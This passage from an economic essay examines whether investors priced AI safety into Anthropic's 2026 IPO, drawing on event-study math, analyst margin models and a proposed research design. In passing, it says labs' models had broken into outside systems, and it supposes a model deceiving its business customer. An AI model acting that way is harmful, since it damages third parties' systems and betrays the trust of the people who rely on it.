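The suit could also have raised or lowered Anthropic's price. Customers might have left OpenAI for Anthropic, or investors might have expected Anthropic to be sued next, since its models had also broken into outside systems. In a 1992 study of bankruptcies, Larry Lang and René Stulz found that competitors' shares fell by about 1% on average when a company failed, but tended to rise in concentrated industries with little debt. A gain for Anthropic is more likely because there are few frontier labs, but less likely because they share the same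 technology.

### The statement of November 18

Anthropic set its IPO price on the same day that its critics published their statement on safety. The price was about 6% above the top of the planned range. *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%* (Wheatley, 2026) covers the jump that followed. *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*, a report carried by KSL, described the next day's rise as coming "despite fears that AI is running amok".

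The price is weak evidence that investors didn't care about safety. Banks collect orders over many days before they set a price, so most of the orders were in before anyone could read the statement. The main charges were also already public. Anthropic had published the change to its pause commitment in February, so after nine months even investors who cared deeply about safety would have had little reason to change their offers. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the statement, and it might have been $83 or $84.

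The prospectus contained worse news than the statement did. In it, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan), and they still paid more than the planned price. This doesn't show that investors were indifferent to the risks either, because they had heard similar warnings from the company for years.

### The fall in AI shares

The larger difficulty is that Anthropic sold its shares during a rout. From October 6 to November 20, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite by 17.9% and the S&P 500 by 11.6%, according to a chart accompanying *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Tangermann reports that people had expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion. It sold at $1.5 trillion, a quarter less, which lies between the Nasdaq's fall and Nvidia's. The state of the market could therefore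 explain the whole shortfall, even if Coxon, the critics and the courts had no effect on the price.

Economists usually deal with this by subtracting the part of a share's return that the market explains. They calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α is the share's usual drift and β measures how strongly it responds to the market. They typically estimate both from at least several months of daily prices. Anthropic had barely two weeks of them by early December, and its relationship with other AI shares kept changing:

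- On November 20 Nvidia fell by 14% and Anthropic fell too.
- On November 23 companies that build AI infrastructure surged, but Anthropic slid (Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*).
- On November 25 the infrastructure companies fell and Anthropic rose, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*.
- On November 30 Anthropic rose by 15.86% while the Nasdaq Composite rose by 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

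If β were 1 and α zero, the abnormal return on November 30 would be more than 14%. An economist looking for the effect of safety news could explain a return that large in almost any way. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) points out that the fall of November 24 had no clear cause at the time. By December 3 the rebound had added roughly $700 billion to the company's value, more than ten times the value of the 4% premium at the offering price.

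A small effect can still show up if researchers average over enough similar events. Suppose other news typically moves a share by s percent a day. The average over n events will then be off by about s/√n, and an effect of size e stands out only if it is at least twice as large as that. So researchers need

n = (2s/e)²

events. In its first two weeks Anthropic's share price typically moved by roughly 8% a day. The table compares that with a calmer share that moves by 3%, and takes the size of the effects from the worked example, where the price rises or falls by 4 as investors' confidence that a lab is careful goes from 0% to 100% or back.

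| Change in investors' confidence | Effect on price | Events needed at 8% a day | Events needed at 3% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.4% | 1,600 | 225 |
| 33 points (as after a serious incident) | 1.3% | about 145 | about 20 |
| 100 points | 4% | 16 | 3 |

The four notable events between July and November 2026 concerned two companies. Even if both had traded publicly throughout, four events would have been too few to reveal an effect of this size, so the absence of a visible reaction is very weak evidence that investors ignore safety. It does rule out a much larger effect, because an offering above the planned range would be hard to explain if investors had thought that safety accounted for half of Anthropic's value and had believed its critics.

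### Who gets hurt matters

No published event study has isolated the effect of safety news on an AI lab's shares, but studies of other kinds of misconduct suggest what one might find. In 2005 Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that had broken environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in fines and other legal penalties. There was little sign of a further loss from damage to their reputations.

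Companies that misled investors fared far worse than polluters. Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found in 2008 that firms caught falsifying their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. A likely reason is that false accounts hurt people who do business with the company and can refuse to trust it again, while pollution hurts outsiders.

If labs follow the same pattern, investors will punish a lab much more for safety failures that hurt its customers, such as a model deceiving the business that uses it, than for failures that hurt others. If a model breaks into an unrelated company's systems, for example, the lab's share price may fall by little more than the legal costs. Investors would then reward a lab for honest, reliable models but pay little for containment, and hardly anything for precautions against harm to the general public.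 This would be consistent with Anthropic's account of its revenue, in which the premium comes from its enterprise customers.

### What analysts put into their models

Analysts' published work on Anthropic is mostly about growth and margins. PitchBook calculated that the May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50%. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product.) PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's margin was about 44%, and that a fair price would be 70 to 81% lower if the margin were below 35%.

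In a model like this, some precautions look expensive because they lower the gross margin. Filters and monitors that run alongside an AI model add to direct costs because they use computing power for every customer request. Safety researchers' salaries don't count as direct costs, so they don't affect the gross margin. At a margin of 44%, direct costs are 56% of revenue. If these were all computing costs and monitoring added a fifth to them, they would rise to about 67% of revenue. Unless customers paid more for the protection, the margin would fall to about 33%, which is below PitchBook's danger line.

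An increase of that size is realistic. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that the first version of its filters against chemical and biological misuse added 23.7% to the computing cost of running a model. A later version added about 1%. Investors who watch gross margins would welcome the cheaper version just as much if it caught fewer attacks, because margins don't measure how well the filters work.

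Governance gets more attention than safety practices, but it also carries little weight. Moving Anthropic's governance rating across the whole range PitchBook thought possible would change the overall score by only 0.6 points out of 10. Investors may also count unusual governance against a lab, because a structure that lets the founders spend on safety against shareholders' wishes also lets them ignore shareholders on everything else. When the shares slid in the first week, Moadel looked for an explanation in the prospectus's disclosures about governance and the supply of shares.

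Market commentators treated Anthropic's shares mainly as a bet on the industry. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) called them a widely accepted proxy for investment in AI as a whole. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research saw the listing as a step towards "reassuring the market about the potential for AI". When the shares fell below their IPO price of $83, an analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while the investment firms Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

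Safety was a small part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. One of the eleven chapters in its investor video covered "Frontier and safety research". Others dealt with computing, enterprise strategy and finances, and three were named after large companies: the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. Drugmakers and insurers are cautious customers that might pay for a safer model. But the filing also warned of a political backlash against Anthropic's stance on safety (Stanciuc), so investors had reasons to see that stance as a risk as well as an attraction.

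### Two readings of the same price

Those who believe that investors reward safety can point to the world's largest share sale. The company selling the shares had built its reputation on safety and told buyers that this reputation attracted customers. Investors also put $3 billion into Safe Superintelligence when it had little to offer besides safety. On this view, analysts rarely mention safety because revenue forecasts already reflect its value, just as they seldom discuss whether an airline's planes are safe.

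The other reading is that investors reward growth rather than safety. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, and an $81 billion business growing that fast would have attracted buyers whatever it said about safety. Investors valued xAI at $250 billion despite its poor safety record and paid more per dollar of revenue for OpenAI. Demand for AI shares also far exceeds supply, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told Semafor in the week of the listing. Buyers who wanted a large American lab that wasn't part of a rocket company had only one choice.

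The second reading fits the evidence better because it explains why labs with very different reputations could all raise money on generous terms. The first may still be right about a small part of the price. But it can't establish that investors would have paid less for a version of Anthropic that had the same customers and reputation and took fewer precautions. Nothing in the share sale suggests that investors could have distinguished that company from the real one.

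### A study that could measure the premium

Better evidence may come once more labs are listed. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Researchers could then compare different labs' share returns on the same day, which would remove most of the swings that affect all AI shares.

Researchers would need to choose the events before looking at the prices. For example, independent readers who didn't know how the market had reacted could select only the announcements that revealed something new about a lab's precautions and little about its abilities or sales. The researchers would then subtract expected fines and repair costs from the change in market value, as Karpoff and his colleagues did, to isolate the change in investors' expectations of the future.

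Finding the part of the premium that comes from customers would also require sales figures. Suppose that after an incident a lab's sales to banks and hospitals fell by 6%, while its sales to less cautious customers fell by 2%. The 4-point difference would be a rough estimate of how much of the cautious customers' spending had depended on the lab's perceived safety. Labs have these figures but seldom publish them in enough detail.

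Safety audits could provide the cleanest events for measuring how investors react. If labs chose when to release their results, they would probably wait for a week with good news about revenue. A regulator could prevent this by randomizing the order of publication, much as the researchers in Gujarat randomly assigned auditors to factories. Investors would then learn about one lab's precautions on each date, and neither the lab nor its critics would have chosen that date.
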